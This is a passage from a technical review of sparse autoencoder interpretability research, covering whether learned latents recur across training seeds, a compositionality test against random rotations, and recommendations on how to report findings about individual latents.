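Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the differences are large. Labels generally carry over to a latent's counterpart when the direction recurs and not otherwise. Each counterpart in this test is the nearest available direction, so another latent, or several together, might have fitted the explanation better.

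Song and colleagues concede that stable latents can still misrepresent what the model does. They also warn that a consistency standard favours frequent patterns and could make researchers overlook rare but important ones, such as those for low-resource languages. The zinc latents in Boltz-1 are an example. They accept that, for other purposes, agreement between subspaces may be a better standard than agreement between latents.

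The three views conflict less once it is clear what is being claimed. A latent found in nearly every run can support a claim about that latent. One that recurs only as part of a subspace can support a claim only about the group of latents that spans the subspace. A latent with neither kind of support can still be worth investigating. The remaining dispute is whether the axes inside a shared subspace reflect anything about the model.

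### Comparing the learned axes with random ones

If the model treated all directions in a subspace alike, a dictionary's axes would describe its behavior no better than any others. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this by checking how well the effects of single latents add up.

For each prompt, they take the 16 latents with the highest activation values at one layer and token. They remove different subsets of these latents' contributions, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and run the remaining layers. The response is a single number, such as how much the model prefers the correct form of a verb to the incorrect one. They measure it for 384 random subsets, fit a model to 256 of them and test it on the other 128. The model assumes that each latent adds a fixed amount to the response whenever it is present:

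predicted response = constant + the sum of the effects of the latents present.

The score is the share of the response's variance that this sum does not explain. It is zero if the latents' effects add up, and it grows the more one latent's effect depends on which others are present. If all later computation were linear, the score would be zero for any set of axes.

Ma and colleagues then split the same total contribution into 16 new pieces by multiplying the matrix of the 16 original contributions by a random rotation that leaves their sum unchanged. The new pieces have the same span, so the test varies only the axes within a fixed subspace. Measures of subspace overlap leave out this comparison.

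The learned axes had a lower median score than the rotated axes in all 18 combinations of three language models and six behaviours. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, individual effects left 0.022 of the variance unexplained with the learned axes and 0.120 with the rotated ones. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the learned axes scored lower than the median of eight rotations on at least 87% of prompts, and usually on nearly all of them. For comparing two numbers in Mistral, the medians were nearly tied, at 0.0646 for the learned axes and 0.0656 for the rotated ones, and the learned axes scored lower on only 54% of prompts. The medians were also close for identifying the indirect object of a sentence in Gemma 3 4B, at 0.0213 for the learned axes and 0.0240 for the rotated ones.

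This is good evidence that the choice of axes within a subspace matters to the model's behaviour. But a random rotation is a weak baseline, because it can give a latent a negative strength or more than its original strength, which never happens when latents are only kept or removed. Across random subsets, each original latent has an average strength of ½ and a standard deviation of ½ under both procedures. The strength is always 0 or 1 with the learned axes, but about a third of the values should fall below 0 or above 1 with rotated axes. Some of the gap could therefore come from unusual activations instead of badly chosen axes. The test also covers only the 16 strongest latents on each prompt, which may exclude many of the rare ones that differ between seeds.

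### Why two different dictionaries could both pass

The 18 comparisons use one published dictionary for each model, so they do not show how the axes from a second seed would score. Two seeds could both beat random rotations and still have no latents in common. A small example is enough to show this. Suppose that the response is the squared length of whatever remains in a three-dimensional subspace. Run A has perpendicular directions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and run B has

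b₁ = (2a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃) / 3

b₂ = (−a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃) / 3

b₃ = (2a₁ − a₂ + 2a₃) / 3.

These are also perpendicular and have length one. No cosine between the runs exceeds 0.67, so every latent is unmatched at a threshold of 0.7. Both runs can write the same activation with positive values:

3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ = 3b₁ + b₂ + 2b₃.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of any subset of perpendicular contributions is the sum of their squared lengths. Individual effects therefore explain the response perfectly in both runs, and both score zero. One of the rotations allowed in the test divides run A's total into

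2a₁ − ⅔a₂ + ⅔a₃, 2a₁ + 4⁄3a₂ − ⅓a₃ and −a₁ + 4⁄3a₂ + ⅔a₃.

These pieces have the same sum but are no longer perpendicular, and they leave 13% of the variance unexplained. A low score can therefore identify a good set of axes without showing that it is the only good one.

Other responses would favour one run. If a later layer reacted only when the component along a₁ passed a threshold, the response would depend on one latent in run A but on a combination of latents in run B. Applying the test to two seeds, with the same prompts and shared subspace, would distinguish these cases. If the scores were equal, the behaviour would give no reason to prefer either set of axes. If one run scored consistently higher, that would suggest the other had missed axes that the model uses.

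In the same experiments, the effects of removing single latents predicted the effect of removing several fairly well, leaving only 2–11% of the variance unexplained across the 18 combinations. Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions for 1,024 combinations of the directions. Individual effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and adding an interaction term for every pair reduced this to 39%. Anyone who wants to claim that a group of latents steers the model should therefore test the group as a whole.

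### Directions that recur across seeds and sizes

Many latents do recur individually, which Peng and colleagues explain with their theory of atomic features. Their theorem shows that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, an exact dictionary with the same number of latents and the same limit on active latents must contain the same features. A dictionary with fewer latents would need at least twice as many active ones on some inputs. The representation would then determine the best axes, and the seed would matter only where training failed to find them.

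A second set of dictionaries was trained with a different seed on Google's text-embedding model, gemini-embedding-2. Two latents count as matched if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Matched in the second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary, first seed | Matched in every larger dictionary, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 59% | 57% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 73% | 73% |
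| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 48% | 49% |

As dictionaries grow, the share of latents that match falls, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but the number that match rises from 470 to almost 18,000. This is consistent with reproducible latents growing in number, but more slowly than irreproducible ones. Frequency is a good guide to which latents are reproducible. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen latent that persisted in all larger dictionaries had an 80–92% chance of being more frequent than a randomly chosen one that did not.

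The core also does not seem to depend entirely on the training data. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15% of principal components. If the shape of the data alone determined the axes, the principal components should agree at least as well. However, this evidence comes from models that turn a whole text into one vector, and Peng and colleagues leave the layers inside ordinary language models for later work.

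Their theory also leaves room for some freedom of basis. Suppose that a latent for animals, with direction a and activation value y, always fires when a latent for dogs, with direction d and value z, does. Then for any λ of at least zero,

ya + zd = (y + λz)a + z(d − λa).

The right-hand side describes another dictionary with the same reconstruction. Its two latents fire on the same texts as those in the first dictionary, but the dog latent now points along d − λa. If a and d are perpendicular and λ is 1.5, the two dog directions have a cosine of 0.55 and do not match. The label "dogs" fits the latent equally well in both runs, but removing the latent subtracts a different vector in each. Matching latents by activation as well as by direction would identify such cases, in which only the claim about what the latent responds to holds across runs, not the claim about its effect.

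### A conclusion that seems to survive without the latents

Some conclusions may not depend on particular latents. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) study small networks that learn to solve differential equations, such as those for heat flow and shock waves. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three sparse autoencoders on each network. Dictionaries from different autoencoder seeds barely agreed. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was 0.33–0.37, and only 1–2% of latents exceeded 0.7. The nearest of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.26 with a given latent.

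Removing a latent that tracks a physical quantity still tended to change only a limited region of the solution. On average, 80% of the effect fell within 32% of the space and time covered by the solution, compared with 59% for principal components. Patil and colleagues conclude that this localisation is a property of the network rather than of any particular dictionary, because it is stable even though the latents are not.

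Their experiments do not establish this. They report stability across seeds of the network, and they take the latents they remove from only the first of the three autoencoders. They put the standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table has values between 0.11 and 0.33, which may include differences between physical quantities. The comparison with control latents is also unclear. They describe the result as an advantage for the latents that track physical quantities, but the difference is positive for four of the six equations, which by their own definition means that the control latents had more localised effects.

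Localisation also follows from where the latents fire. These networks compute their output as a linear function of the layer under study, so removing a latent changes the output at each point by its activation value times a constant. The map of the effect is therefore a map of where the latent fires, and any dictionary whose latents fire in small regions will have localised effects. Because this is a property of sparse dictionaries in general, it could well hold for every seed without showing that any particular latent is a unit of the network.

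A stronger test would be to find the latent in each autoencoder that best tracks a shock wave and compare the maps of these latents' effects. If the maps agreed, one could claim that every run contains a latent for the shock wave with the same effect on the solution, even if the decoder directions differed. The researcher would have to select the latents on one part of the data and compare them on another, because the best of 512 latents will track almost anything to some extent.

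### What to report about a latent

Researchers reporting on a single latent should state how many other runs they checked, how many of those contained it, what threshold they used, and whether they matched by direction, activation or both. The number of runs checked matters because a latent that appears in 78% of runs would still be missing from two others about 5% of the time. With ten other runs, a latent would have the same 5% chance of being missing from all of them if it appeared in only 26% of runs.

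If the latent does not recur, the next step is to compare its group with groups in other runs. The comparison should include how the group was formed, how many dimensions it spans, and its overlap alongside both the chance level and a stricter baseline, such as the score for randomly chosen latents. For a claim about one latent, the share of its direction that lies in the other group's span is more informative than the average overlap.

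Finally, the report should state whether anyone intervened on the latent alone or on the whole group. In the months example, the two interventions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model still represents the month. Li's experiments with image models show that even two matched latents can affect the output differently, so a result for one latent may not hold for its counterpart.

The zinc latents in Boltz-1 respond to zinc sites but do not recur reliably. The groups around them and around the HRD latent overlap no more than the groups around uninterpretable latents, and Jedryszek and Crook did not test the effect of removing either the zinc latents or their groups. These results support calling the latents detectors of zinc sites in the run that produced them, but not claiming that Boltz-1 has a separate unit for zinc.
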